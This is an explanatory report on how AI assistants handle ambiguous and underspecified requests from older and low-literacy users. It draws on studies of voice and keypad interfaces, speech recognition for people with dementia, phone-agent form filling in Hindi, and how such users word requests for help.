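# Inferring What Older and Low-Literacy Users Want from AI Assistants

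## What it means to infer intent, and who the users are

An AI assistant is a program that answers or acts on requests made in everyday speech or writing. It can set a reminder, send a message or look up a bus time. Everyday requests leave out a lot. Suppose a 78-year-old woman tells the assistant on her phone, "Remind me about the doctor on Friday." She may want a reminder that goes off on Friday, or she may have an appointment on Friday and want the reminder the evening before. Or she may have forgotten when the appointment is and want to hear the time. She also has not said what time the reminder should go off, and if she sees both a heart specialist and a family doctor, "the doctor" could be either.

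Her *intent* is what she wants done or wants to know, as she would confirm if asked, which makes her the judge of it. An assistant that moves the appointment because she ought to see the doctor sooner has not inferred her intent, even if the advice is good. It has engaged in *paternalism*, which means interfering with a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good.

An *ambiguous request* has words that fit more than one reading, as "on Friday" does here, so the assistant has to choose between readings. An *underspecified request* leaves out something the assistant needs to do what the user meant, such as the hour, so the assistant has to get the missing fact. Her request is both ambiguous and underspecified.

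Researchers define underspecification differently. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for AI agents, separates requests with several valid readings from requests that cannot succeed until the agent gets missing information. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, also exclude ambiguity and study only missing information. But *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts a name that could refer to two different things as underspecification. Two papers that report how models handle "underspecified" requests may therefore have tested different failures.

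Whether a request is clear also depends on its context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context do not determine which sequence of actions the user intended. For example, "the doctor" is clear enough when the calendar has one appointment, but not when it has three. An assistant may therefore be able to infer intent better with *personal context*, which is the messages, photos, calendar, past conversations and similar data that it can consult about its user. One test of whether it should consult this data is *contextual integrity*, the theory that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it.

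An assistant can respond to such a request in three ways. It can ask a *clarifying question* to settle what the user meant before acting. It can make a *stated assumption*, telling the user which reading it has taken ("I'll remind you on Thursday at six about Friday's appointment") and then proceeding, while leaving room for the user to object. Or it can proceed without indicating that anything was missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the replies of AI research agents into these same three classes. A *breakdown* occurs when a reply does not fit what the user was trying to do, and *repair* is whatever either side does to get past it.

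### Fixed commands and language models

*Reducing working memory load in spoken dialogue systems* (Wolters, Georgila and colleagues, 2009) lists the parts of a spoken dialogue system. Speech recognition turns spoken words into text. A language-understanding component works out what the text means and what the speaker wants. A dialogue manager controls the exchange, and two more components compose the reply and speak it.

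The original Google Home and Amazon Alexa interpreted commands mostly by matching them to templates. In *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, Zubatiy, Mathur and colleagues (2027) describe exchanges that succeeded only if the command fitted one of a finite set. A reminder template, for example, has a trigger phrase and blanks for the subject and the time. The program fills in the blanks and runs the corresponding function. Engineers call each such function an "intent", which is confusing because a user may well want something for which the program has no function.

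Systems of this kind could ask for a missing detail, so long as the designers had foreseen it. Vipperla, Wolters and Renals, in *Spoken Dialogue Interfaces for Older People*, describe an appointment-booking service that took people through three blanks in a fixed order: which health professional, which half-day, which half-hour. Nobody could skip a stage. (This was a *Wizard-of-Oz study*, an experiment in which a hidden person plays the part of the computer system. Here the hidden person did the listening and understanding, while software ran the rest of the dialogue.)

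The assistants could not handle requests that didn't fit the templates. Zubatiy and her co-workers placed Google Home devices with 26 pairs of people for ten weeks at a time. Each pair was an older adult with *mild cognitive impairment* (memory or thinking problems greater than expected for a person's age but short of dementia) and a care partner. One user told the device that it was their 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift suggestions. It replied, "I don't know how to help with that." The commands were hard to learn, and care partners tended to do the work themselves rather than keep teaching the commands.

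A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and the newer Alexa, has learned from a large amount of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever it receives, rather than match it against a list. It will therefore suggest ideas for a 49th anniversary however the user words the question. Zubatiy and colleagues are now running a language-model companion called Robin on Echo Dot speakers in an assisted-living community. They see conversations of more than five minutes and dozens of turns, whereas their earlier deployments typically recorded single commands.

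The flat refusal has largely gone. It was frustrating, but the user knew that nothing had happened. Older assistants could also go wrong silently, by mishearing one command as another, but the actions they could take were limited. A language model that lacks a detail can fill in something likely and carry on, and the result reads as smoothly as a correct one. If the model is connected to a calendar or a phone's messages, it acts on its wrong assumption. The woman, for example, gets a polite confirmation and a reminder for nine on Friday, an hour after her appointment began.

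Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly gave a direct answer when asked to answer it. They were even less likely to ask for clarification when given retrieved documents. Guessing is also right often enough to hide the problem. Huang and colleagues report that on MediQ, a test of medical dialogue, a model with 30 billion parameters gets roughly 60 to 70% of cases right from the incomplete opening information alone. A user who cannot easily check the answers has no way to tell which ones are wrong. These laboratory tests show that models tend to answer without asking, but they did not include older or low-literacy users and don't measure how often this harms them.

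### What changes with age

Most studies of *older adults* recruit people aged 60 or 65 and over, though some start at 50. Ageing tends to slow information processing and strain *working memory*, the capacity to hold and use a few pieces of information for a short time. Vocabulary holds up and may even grow. Vipperla and colleagues saw this pattern when they gave four cognitive tests to 26 people aged 50 to 85 and 24 people aged 18 to 30, matched for education and gender. Vocabulary scores rose with age, while speed, working memory and abstract reasoning fell. Such a comparison cannot fully separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up in a different generation.

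Psychologists disagree about how much of the cognitive decline in old age has a single cause. On one account, mental slowing comes first and causes memory and reasoning to decline. But Wolters and colleagues cite evidence that the rate of decline differs from task to task, and that abstract reasoning has to be included as a separate factor. They are also wary of design rules based on the general pattern of decline, such as a cap on the number of spoken options. Different authors recommend two, four or seven options, and the strain on the user depends heavily on what the task involves.

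Wolters and colleagues report that abilities vary far more among older people than in any other age group, so averages are more misleading for them than for younger people. They also review an earlier study in which hearing, working memory and selective attention predicted how well people used telephone menus. Age made no difference once the researchers accounted for those abilities. The way people talk to a machine does not follow age closely either. An assistant that switches to simple words and a slow voice because of a user's age will misjudge many users.

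### What low literacy is

*Low literacy* is difficulty reading or writing everyday text. The main international measure is a test that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, gives to adults aged 16 to 65 about once a decade. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* defines literacy as "accessing, understanding, evaluating and reflecting on written texts" to reach one's goals and take part in society. It counts scores in the lowest two of six bands, Level 1 and below, as low.

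By that standard 26% of adults in the participating OECD countries had low literacy in 2023, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*: 17% at Level 1 and 9% below it. Japan had 10%, Chile 53%. People at Level 1 can understand a short text and find information on a page when the question points to it fairly plainly. Most of those below it can manage sentences and short, simple paragraphs. (The figure of 31%, or "almost one in three", which also circulates, counts people with low literacy *or* low numeracy.)

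Low literacy seldom means that a person cannot read at all. The OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* found that most adults with low skills judge most test sentences correctly, but slowly and less reliably. Adults at Level 1 take around six seconds per sentence, compared with around four at the top of the scale. Someone who reads like this can probably get through a two-line question from an assistant, but a four-paragraph reply that states its assumption in the third paragraph would be harder. The survey tests reading, so it provides no direct evidence of how these adults write requests.

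The usual worldwide figures come from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* gives them as 739 million young people and adults without basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women, and an adult literacy rate of 88%. UNDP's *The words that change lives* still used the 739 million figure in September 2026. UNESCO counts people as either literate or not, and many who score at Level 1 on the OECD scale would presumably count as literate.

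Limited command of a language can look like low literacy. In 2023 the OECD survey added a short interview, in 43 languages, for people who couldn't complete the full questionnaire because of a language barrier, and then estimated their scores. Almost all scored at the bottom of the scale, but the OECD reports that 91% were born abroad and 31% had a qualification beyond secondary school. A nurse newly arrived in Denmark may score at the bottom in Danish yet read novels in Arabic. An assistant that speaks Arabic would help her far more than one that uses simpler Danish.

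Inexperience with digital devices is separate from both age and low literacy. AARP, the American association for people over 50, found in autumn 2025 that adults aged 50 and over own devices at about the same rate as those aged 18 to 49, and that 35% own a home assistant. However, owning a device doesn't mean someone is comfortable using it.

### Who uses assistants

Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) draws on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. The table gives percentages of each age group.

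| Age | Ever use chatbots, 2024 | Ever use chatbots, 2026 | Use chatbots daily | Have a smart speaker with AI | Extremely or very confident with chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55 | 66 | 31 | 33 | 31 |
| 30–49 | 41 | 61 | 34 | 41 | 23 |
| 50–64 | 25 | 42 | 19 | 36 | 12 |
| 65+ | 12 | 23 | 7 | 24 | 6 |

Use among people aged 65 and over has nearly doubled in two years, though Pew changed the wording of its question. About equal shares of them now use smart speakers and chatbots. Among everyone aged 50 and over, AARP found that 19% used platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot and 59% had no interest in them, while about half used or were interested in a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa.

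Figures by reading level are harder to find, and education is the closest substitute. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) summarises US Census Bureau data from June 2025, in which 29.6% of people who had not finished high school reported that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, compared with 46.1% of those with a high school diploma. Education is a crude proxy, though, as the OECD's *Who are the adults with low foundational skills?* reports low literacy or numeracy among 54% of adults who did not complete upper-secondary school and 16% of graduates.

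### Two groups that overlap

The OECD found that 43% of adults aged 55 to 65 had low literacy or numeracy, compared with 24% of those aged 16 to 25. When its analysts grouped low-skilled adults by background, the largest group was older native-born people from families with little education, but it included less than half of them. About a fifth were in a group made up mostly of migrants facing a language barrier, and the rest were largely younger native speakers with no obvious disadvantage in their background.

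The link between age and low skills also varies by country. After controlling for education and other background factors, the gap between older and younger adults is not statistically significant in Sweden or New Zealand, but it exceeds 20 percentage points in Korea and Chile. The survey covers no one over 65, the age at which many studies of older adults begin.

Many older people read very well. One participant in the Robin study, a former English teacher, said the assistant's discussion of her book felt like "a student who used SparkNotes", a study guide. A trial with people like her could show whether an assistant's questions overload working memory. It would reveal little about a 35-year-old man who reads with effort but can easily keep several spoken options in mind. Evidence from one group can reasonably suggest guesses about the other, but those guesses still need testing.

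Inferring intent follows much the same order for both groups. The assistant receives the request, which may already contain errors, and reads the wording. It then decides whether to ask a question, state an assumption or simply act. Any question it asks must be one the person can answer, and if it searches personal context for the missing detail, it should go no further than the request warrants. It leaves the choice with the user and recovers from its mistakes. Its developers then have to test the result with the people who will use it.

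## Taking in the request: voice, text and transcription errors

A request can go wrong before the assistant starts to interpret it. The woman who wants a reminder about the doctor might type her request, say it to a smart speaker, tap pictures on a screen, or call a phone line and talk or press keys. Typing avoids speech recognition errors, but she has to spell the words and find the keys. If she speaks, software has to work out when she has finished and which words she used.

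### Choosing a channel

People who read little do worst with text interfaces. *Designing mobile interfaces for novice and low-literacy users* (Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues, 2011) tested text, graphical and spoken interfaces on mobile phones with 58 people who could read a little or not at all. First-time users could not use the text version. Task completion was highest with the graphical version, though people who understood the spoken dialogue finished faster. *Evaluation of IVR Data Collection UIs for Untrained Rural Users* (Lerer, Ward and Amarasinghe, 2010) describes a similar comparison using banking tasks. People hesitated to press buttons and preferred to talk, but the spoken system's rigid replies confused them.

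On a basic phone, users can only speak or press keys, and studies from around 2009 disagree about which works better. In *Speech vs. touch-tone*, Sherwani and colleagues (2009) gave literate and low-literate users equivalent spoken and keypad versions of a telephone information service. Both groups completed significantly more tasks by speaking, and literacy affected success with both versions. The users were community health workers in Pakistan, and the speech recogniser was 93% accurate. According to Lerer and colleagues, an instructor also guided the users through a series of practice tasks before the test.

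An early prototype from the same research project played health brochures aloud over the phone. Health workers preferred listening to reading but could not easily absorb long passages, according to the National Academies' *Telephone-Based Speech Interfaces for Access to Information by Nonliterate Users*. The team made the system more interactive and tested it again with 23 health workers.

Patel, Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite in *A Comparative Study of Speech and Dialed Input Voice Interfaces*, which tested 45 small-scale farmers in Gujarat, India. Nearly three-quarters had less than an eighth-grade education, and none had used a voice interface before. Farmers using the keypad completed 74% of tasks, while those using speech completed 61%. The recogniser was 94% accurate, about as good as the one in Pakistan, so recognition alone can't explain the difference. Patel and colleagues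 attribute the result to the awkwardness of single-word commands, and note that simple, linear tasks suited the keypad. Completion also fell from 67% to 42% when a caller met at least one recognition error. Among the best-educated farmers, speech did slightly better than the keypad.

*HIV health information access using spoken dialogue systems* (Grover, Plauche and colleagues, 2009) found that low-literacy and semi-literate users in Botswana preferred the keypad to speech, although they performed about equally well with both.

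Keypads can also be hard to use. Lerer and colleagues sent an automated phone survey to rural Ugandan schoolteachers, most of whom had never used such a system. They tried a version that mixed key presses with spoken answers on 20 teachers, and its success rate was 8%. More than half failed at the first step, pressing 1 to begin. The team then dropped the keypad, shortened the prompts to questions like "What is your name?" and had a Ugandan record them. Success rose to 63%, though the system only had to record the answers, not interpret them.

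Practice, the wording of the prompts and the type of task seem to matter at least as much as whether users speak or press keys. The spoken systems in Gujarat and Pakistan also expected set commands, whereas newer ones can handle whole sentences.

Maurya (2026), in *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, tried several survey channels with 315 women in rural northern India, 38% of whom had no formal schooling. The survey's ten questions covered topics from age to contraception. On average, women answered 46% of them when a local volunteer read from a paper form, 51% on a web form and 74% when a plain automated voice asked by phone. They answered 89% when a phone agent spoke more slowly, used local forms of address and made small listening noises.

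The women in the paper group didn't have to read anything, so literacy cannot be the only barrier. Some may not have wanted to discuss contraception with a volunteer. Maurya did not assign the channels at random, and each volunteer handled only one, so differences between volunteers could explain part of the gap. The completion figures also don't show whether the agent recorded the answers correctly.

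Phone lines also work on any handset. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes the AIEP Initiative, in which five teams built services that answer farmers' questions in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. WhatsApp worked well for younger farmers and those comfortable with digital devices, many of whom already used it. Women and elderly farmers more often lacked a suitable phone, digital skills or familiarity with the technology, and the teams found telephone lines "indispensable" for reaching them. These findings come from the teams' experience, not from a measured comparison of channels.

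Digital Green, an AIEP team, moved from the messaging service Telegram to its own Android app. Its rural users found pictures and taps easier than typing or recording a question, especially the first time. A phone line cannot offer pictures, and its answers have to be short enough to follow by ear. Collis and colleagues therefore recommend running more than one channel, such as WhatsApp and a phone line, even though that costs more to build and maintain.

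### Deciding that the speaker has finished

A spoken request passes through several programs in turn. Collis and colleagues give the example of a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who asks in Swahili when to plant. The service transcribes her question and translates it into English. A language model writes an answer from planting guides and a weather forecast, and the service translates the answer into Swahili and reads it aloud. She hears it five to eight seconds after asking.

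Before any of this can start, the software has to detect that she has stopped talking. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed length of silence, but people also pause in the middle of a sentence. Suppose the woman with the doctor's appointment says "Remind me about the doctor", stops for a second to recall the day, and adds "on Friday". An assistant that waits half a second will act on the first five words. Those words make a complete sentence, so the later programs cannot detect that anything is missing.

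A longer wait slows every exchange. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) measures the trade-off on recordings of Turkish speech, in which the median pause within a speaker's turn lasted half a second. To interrupt no more than 10% of those pauses, an agent with a fixed timeout had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn. The wait was only about a tenth of a second shorter when a language model judged from the words whether the speaker had finished.

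Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026), in *FormBharo*, set their Hindi phone agent to wait 0.6 seconds. On the Turkish recordings, a fixed wait of that length would interrupt between a tenth and a half of the pauses, though Hindi callers may pause differently. However, if the caller starts talking again while the agent is preparing a reply, the agent drops the reply and goes back to listening.

Fixed timeouts are harder on slow speakers. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, recommend waiting longer for people with dementia and adapting the timing to how each person talks. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) lists slower pacing and prompts that allow longer turns among the recurring recommendations for older users.

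Starting a request can also be difficult. In the recordings that Cohn and colleagues analysed, two people with dementia had so much trouble with the wake word, "Alexa", that few of their commands registered. A physical or on-screen button would avoid that problem. If the user can also press it to stop recording, the software doesn't have to guess when the request has ended.

### Recognising older and impaired speakers

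The usual score for a recogniser is its *word error rate*, which is the number of words it substituted, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. If it gets one word wrong in "turn on the bedroom light", the rate is 0.2, whether it wrote "bathroom" for "bedroom" or "off" for "on".

Cohn and colleagues took recordings of 83 older Americans reading Alexa commands aloud and ran them through two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The word error rate averaged about 0.12 for people with no cognitive impairment, 0.14 for people with mild cognitive impairment and 0.32 for people with dementia. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. The dementia group was older on average, but its higher error rate remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with voice assistants.

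The gap was widest for commands that control devices, such as switching on a light, but the groups did about equally well with reminders. Quiet speech and unsteady loudness were associated with more errors, and both were more common in the dementia group.

Cohn and colleagues chose small and medium versions of Whisper over stronger recognisers because they run on a laptop, which keeps the recordings private. The gap between people with and without dementia was already much smaller with the medium version than with the small one, so a larger version might narrow it further.

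However, read sentences are easier to transcribe than ordinary talk. Cohn and colleagues expect bigger gaps when people have to find their own words, possibly including a gap for mild cognitive impairment. An earlier study found a gap for that group even with read commands, 0.27 against 0.22. Reading also removes much of the need to pause for thought. The people with dementia spoke more slowly but were silent for a smaller share of the time, perhaps because they paused less after "Alexa". We can therefore learn little from the recordings about how often an assistant would cut someone off for pausing to think.

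One command was a request to call a ten-digit phone number, where a wrong digit would mean calling a stranger. The researchers left it out of the analysis because it produced many errors for every group.

The study doesn't cover people with low literacy. The task required reading, and all but two of the 83 participants had at least some college education. For many people who read little, the bigger obstacle may be the language they speak. The AIEP teams found English, Hindi and Swahili fairly easy to support, but struggled with Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar.

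### How a mushroom became a mosquito

Farming vocabulary caused errors even in Hindi. Collis and colleagues describe a question about mushrooms, a word that a Hindi speaker may pronounce "mushraum". The software transcribed it as the similar-sounding "machchharon", which the translation program turned into "mosquitoes", so the search engine looked up the wrong subject.

The mistake was already in the Hindi text, which the translator translated correctly. But translation made the mistake harder to find, because a model that received only the English had a valid English word and no hint of how the farmer's word had sounded.

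Typing can lead to similar errors. The word for paddy, the rice crop, can be spelled "dhaan" or "dhan" in Roman letters, and two of the best translation programs sometimes translated it as "money". Collis and colleagues note that recent language models can work directly from Hindi or Swahili for some tasks. That would remove a translation step, shorten the delay and give the model the farmer's own words.

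### What transcription errors do to a whole call

Dalmia and colleagues measured how such errors add up over a whole conversation with FormBharo ("fill the form" in Hindi), a phone agent that enrols low-income mothers in a programme of care during and after pregnancy. It is now being piloted in rural Maharashtra with the Indian charity ARMMAN. The enrolment form has 12 fields, and the agent asks for one thing at a time.

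Language models handle the parts of the call that involve interpreting or producing speech. One extracts the answer from the transcript, so that "My pregnancy is three months along" becomes the number 3 in the right field, and another phrases the next question.

Fixed rules handle everything else. They check that a phone number has ten digits and that a child's date of birth is in the past. If a value fails, the agent asks again, up to a limit. After that, it skips the question or, for an essential field such as the district, ends the call. The rules also determine the next question, so a caller who isn't pregnant is never asked how many months along she is.

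The rules repaired some of the models' mistakes. With perfect transcripts, Gemini 3 Flash extracted 96% of individual answers correctly, but the finished forms were 100% correct because all its errors were numbers in the wrong data format, which the rules converted. The rules can't repair an answer that is wrong but plausible. A phone number with one misheard digit still has ten digits, and a misheard "yes" or "no" can send the caller down the wrong branch of the form.

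To test the system without real callers' data, Dalmia and colleagues invented five callers and simulated each one taking 48 possible routes through the form, giving 240 calls. They made four versions of each call: one in good conditions, one with background noise, one with a changed microphone distance and one with unusually fast or slow speech. This produced 960 simulated calls.

A language model wrote the answers, and five women aged 18 to 35 recorded them one at a time. The scripts left out the hesitations, self-corrections and partial answers of real callers, so the results may be too favourable. The researchers did make the test harder by choosing names and numbers that are difficult to transcribe. The recordings include no older voices, so the benchmark can't measure how well the agent would understand an older caller.

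The best of 11 language models extracted 99.8% of answers correctly from perfect transcripts. The table shows the percentage of form fields that were correct at the end of the call, first with perfect transcripts and then with transcripts from three commercial speech recognisers.

| Language model | Perfect transcript | Scribe v2 | Saaras v3 | Nova-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.0 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 87.1 |
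| GPT-5.5 | 99.95 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.7 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 84.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.6 | 58.7 | 90.9 | 86.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 83.4 |
| Median of all 11 | 99.4 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 85.5 |

The largest fall, about 41 points, came from pairing GLM-5.1 with Scribe v2, but this was an outlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost less than 7 points with the same recogniser, and GLM-5.1 lost about 9 with Saaras v3. The median fall was between 7 and 8 points with Scribe v2 or Saaras v3, and nearly 14 with Nova-3.

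Even at a typical accuracy of 92%, a call with about ten questions produces nearly one wrong entry on average. Dalmia and colleagues warn that wrong entries could delay or deny a mother's access to care.

Results on perfect transcripts were a poor guide to which model to choose. Mistral Medium 3.5 came last on those transcripts but did better than GPT-5.5 on transcripts from Scribe v2. A developer would have to test the transcription system and the model together to find that out.

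Word error rate also misranked the recognisers. Nova-3 had the best score of the five that Dalmia and colleagues compared, at 0.83, but its transcripts led to the least accurate forms of the three recognisers they tested all the way to a completed form. Taken literally, 0.83 would mean that most words were wrong, but the completed forms were too accurate for that. The measure counts any difference in how a word is written as an error, even "Laxmi" for "Lakshmi".

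The researchers therefore also calculated a version in which a language model first discards differences that leave the meaning or sound much the same. Nova-3 then scored 0.104, the second worst of the five, while Scribe v2 scored 0.062.

The recogniser made many more mistakes with people with dementia, at an error rate of 0.32, but that rate doesn't measure how many commands would have failed. Some errors would have been harmless, while a single wrong word could have switched off the wrong light.

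### When the transcript is doubtful

Many recognisers give each word or phrase a confidence score. A low score on a word that matters, such as the day of an appointment, is a good reason to check before acting. A high score doesn't guarantee the word is right, so a word is still worth checking if a mistake would be serious and hard to notice.

The simplest check is to read the detail back to the caller, but FormBharo's benchmark marks a reply as wrong if the agent repeats the caller's answer. The agent acknowledges each answer with a phrase such as "all right" and moves on, so if it records a mother's phone number wrongly, she has no chance to catch the error. This keeps the call short, but Dalmia and colleagues say that large-scale use needs ways to confirm or correct what the agent recorded. Hearing all 12 fields read back would be tiresome, but the phone number and the child's date of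 birth would take a few seconds.

If the recogniser can't recognise a sentence, a narrower question may get an answer it can. In the Gujarat service, "I want to ask a question" was too long for the system to recognise, so it prompted the caller to say yes or no to whether they wanted to ask a question. A current assistant could keep the parts it recognised and ask only for what is missing, such as the day. For a long number it could also offer the keypad, though the Ugandan survey is a reason not to make the keypad the only option.

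Odd content is another sign of a transcription error. A farmer who appears to be asking how to grow mosquitoes almost certainly said something else, and a language model with the original Hindi might work out what. If it settles on mushrooms, that is still a guess, so it should say "You're asking about mushrooms" before giving the advice to let the farmer correct it.

Cohn and colleagues suggest that the assistant save doubtful transcripts with their recordings, so that the user or an authorised caregiver can correct them later without time pressure. People often fail to notice recognition errors during a conversation, and correcting them on the spot adds to the mental load for someone with cognitive impairment. The corrections could also help adapt the recogniser to that person's voice. Cohn and colleagues want the user to control whether a caregiver can hear the recordings, since these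 may include things the user would not want family to hear. A later review cannot fix a reminder that was due before it, so the assistant still needs to check an appointment time when the user asks for the reminder.

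## How older and low-literacy users phrase requests

Even with a perfect transcript, an assistant has to work out what the person meant. Researchers have recorded older people booking appointments, asking for help with their phones and looking up health information. There is much less evidence on how people with low literacy word their requests, and most of it is indirect.

### Social and factual speakers

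The most detailed study, *Being Old Doesn't Mean Acting Old* (Wolters, Georgila and colleagues, 2009), analysed 447 dialogues with versions of the simulated appointment-booking service described earlier. Twenty-six older and 24 younger people each booked nine appointments. A hidden person did the listening and understood nearly everything, so speech-recognition errors don't distort the comparison between the age groups.

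The researchers counted 34 features of each person's speech, such as the number of words, how often the person said "please" and how often they volunteered information. A clustering program then grouped people who talked in similar ways, without using their ages. To score each grouping, the researchers took a person's average distance from the rest of their own group (*a*) and their distance from the nearest other group (*b*), and divided (*b* − *a*) by the larger of the two. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score above 0.5 suggests a reasonable structure. The best groupings scored between 0.61 and 0.80.

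The researchers first set aside two older people whose unusual speech would have distorted the result. They then ran the program on four sets of features. Most of the best solutions had two groups, which the researchers called "social" and "factual", and 41 of the remaining 48 people stayed in the same group across all four sets. The table shows averages for those 41 people over all nine bookings.

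| | Social (11 older, 1 younger) | Factual (8 older, 21 younger) |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | 350 | 99 |
| Times the person volunteered information | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| "Please" | 14.6 | 3.2 |
| Words of thanks | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| "Yes" | 16.3 | 25.7 |
| Other ways of agreeing | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| Words about the conversation itself | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Utterances the researchers could not interpret | 5.9 | 0.4 |

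Almost all the social speakers were older, but 9 of the 26 older people (35%) were in the factual group after the researchers placed the less clear cases by majority vote.

Social speakers talked to the service much as they might to a receptionist. One caller began with "good morning" and offered two possible days and times, "if at all possible", before the service had asked for a day or time. The service ignored all of this because it handled one detail at a time. When it later offered Friday morning, the caller accepted, then added one time they couldn't make and another that would suit them. A program that stopped processing the reply at the acceptance would miss both times.

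A language model can keep such details, but it has to work out which ones matter to the request. "Good morning" doesn't affect the booking, but "if at all possible" does, because it marks the time as a preference that the caller might give up. Restrictions can also be ambiguous. Wolters and her co-workers give the example "I can only make afternoons on Mondays", which could mean that Monday is the only day the speaker is free in the afternoon, or just that the speaker can't come on Monday mornings.

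Suppose the woman with the doctor's appointment is a social speaker. She might say, "Could you remind me about the doctor on Friday, please? My daughter's driving me, and she can't get away before twelve." The second sentence suggests that the appointment is in the afternoon, even though it looks like chat. It doesn't give the exact time, so an assistant that entered twelve o'clock in her calendar would be making that time up.

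With practice, factual speakers used fewer greetings, thanks and similar remarks. Their average fell from 3.4 to 0.8 between their first three bookings and their last three, while the average for social speakers fell only from 12.6 to 11.5. The two groups were about equally successful at booking appointments, but social speakers were less satisfied and less likely to feel that the system had understood them. The hidden person usually had understood them, but had no way to acknowledge the extra information.

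Among the older people, gender, years of education and scores on four cognitive tests did not predict whether someone would be social or factual. The study had only 26 older people, so it could have missed moderate differences. Wolters and colleagues recommend adapting to how a person behaves instead of how old they are, and a few turns of conversation would usually give an assistant some evidence of that behavior. However, within the factual group, older members agreed in words other than "yes" 5.6 times on average, compared with 0.2 times for younger members, so an assistant has to accept "that's fine" as a yes.

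Bost and Moore (2014), in *An Analysis of Older Users' Interactions with Spoken Dialogue Systems*, returned to these dialogues to find out why the older people's were longer. The main causes were polite words, extra information relevant to the task, and answers in full sentences. Only the extra information changes what the assistant should do, and cutting a long request down to its first clause or a few keywords risks removing it.

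Bost and Moore also found that people with higher cognitive scores had shorter dialogues. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but Bost and Moore looked at all the users together, while Wolters and her co-workers compared older people with each other. The younger people scored higher on most of the tests and spoke less, which could explain at least part of the link between scores and dialogue length. An assistant should not take a long, polite request as a sign of confusion.

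The older participants were highly educated, and the service was far more rigid than a current assistant. Still, people may differ in similar ways when they talk to chatbots. For *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, Moshfeghi (2026) held focus groups with ten older people in the UK. An 82-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment said he had to treat chatbots "as human beings" to use them. A 71-year-old woman said she treated hers "as a supercomputer".

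### What requests for help leave out

Someone whose phone has stopped working properly may not know what to call the problem. In *Helping the Helper*, Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) asked older people to message the research team whenever they had a question about a phone or tablet, for up to eight weeks. The researchers did not pay participants but helped them with their problems.

The researchers received few messages because many participants asked family or other trusted helpers first and wrote to the researchers only if that failed. The team therefore also recruited helpers, who passed on messages that older people had sent them. In total, it collected 57 requests from 27 people aged 60 to 87, 17 of whom had joined through a helper. The requests concerned 34 apps and ran from 5 to 223 words, with a median of 65. All were in writing, and only nine came with a screenshot.

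Sharifi and her co-workers identified four characteristics that made the requests hard to act on. A request could have more than one.

| Label in the study | Requests | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | 24 | Basic context is missing, such as the device or app | Something on a phone is "blown up so huge I can't move it" |
| Under-specification | 13 | A relevant detail is missing | A woman watching a cooking video "can't understand what they're saying" |
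| Over-specification | 12 | The request includes details that don't matter | A woman needs a phone top-up statement so that her son can claim the money back |
| Verbosity | 9 | The amount of detail hides the main problem | A man compares two computers' start screens before asking how to remove the clickbait |

The first two labels both describe what this report calls underspecified requests, but they differ in how much is missing. One covers requests that left out the device or the app, without which a helper can hardly begin. The "under-specified" requests gave more to work with but left out a detail that would change the answer, such as whether the person wanted to cancel a taxi ride already under way or one booked for later.

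Some of these requests are also ambiguous. The woman's request about the cooking video could mean she needs more volume, subtitles or a translation. A 60-year-old man wrote that his books weren't syncing between his phone and tablet, that he couldn't download new ones and that the text was too small. The complaint about text size could apply to the phone, the tablet or just the new books. An assistant would do well to separate his three problems before trying to solve any of them.

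Over-specification and verbosity don't in themselves make a request underspecified or ambiguous, and the extra words may even contain the missing detail. A 66-year-old woman complained that she could no longer watch her wolf videos with her phone or iPad held sideways, because the picture had stopped turning. The subject of the videos is irrelevant, but the rest of her complaint points quite clearly to a screen-rotation setting. The woman who mentioned her son's reimbursement gave a reason to look for a proper statement with a date and an amount, since his company may not accept anything less.

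We can't tell from the diary how far these habits come with age, because it had no younger participants for comparison. People of any age leave out which app they are using. The messages sent straight to the researchers were probably also harder than average, since easier problems would often have gone to a relative. The study is more useful as a list of what goes wrong than as an estimate of how often it does. (Sharifi and her co-workers went on to test whether a language model could rephrase the requests.)

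### Descriptions in place of names

Some participants in the diary study used their own words for features whose names they didn't know or couldn't recall. One wrote "screen going dark" to mean dark mode, which gives apps a black background. Another described a locked phone as the "power going off", and a third called voice commands "tongue".

Sharifi and colleagues give two possible reasons. General vocabulary holds up well in old age, but many older people first encountered phone terms late in life. They may also have more trouble finding a word while dealing with an unfamiliar problem, and use a vaguer one instead.

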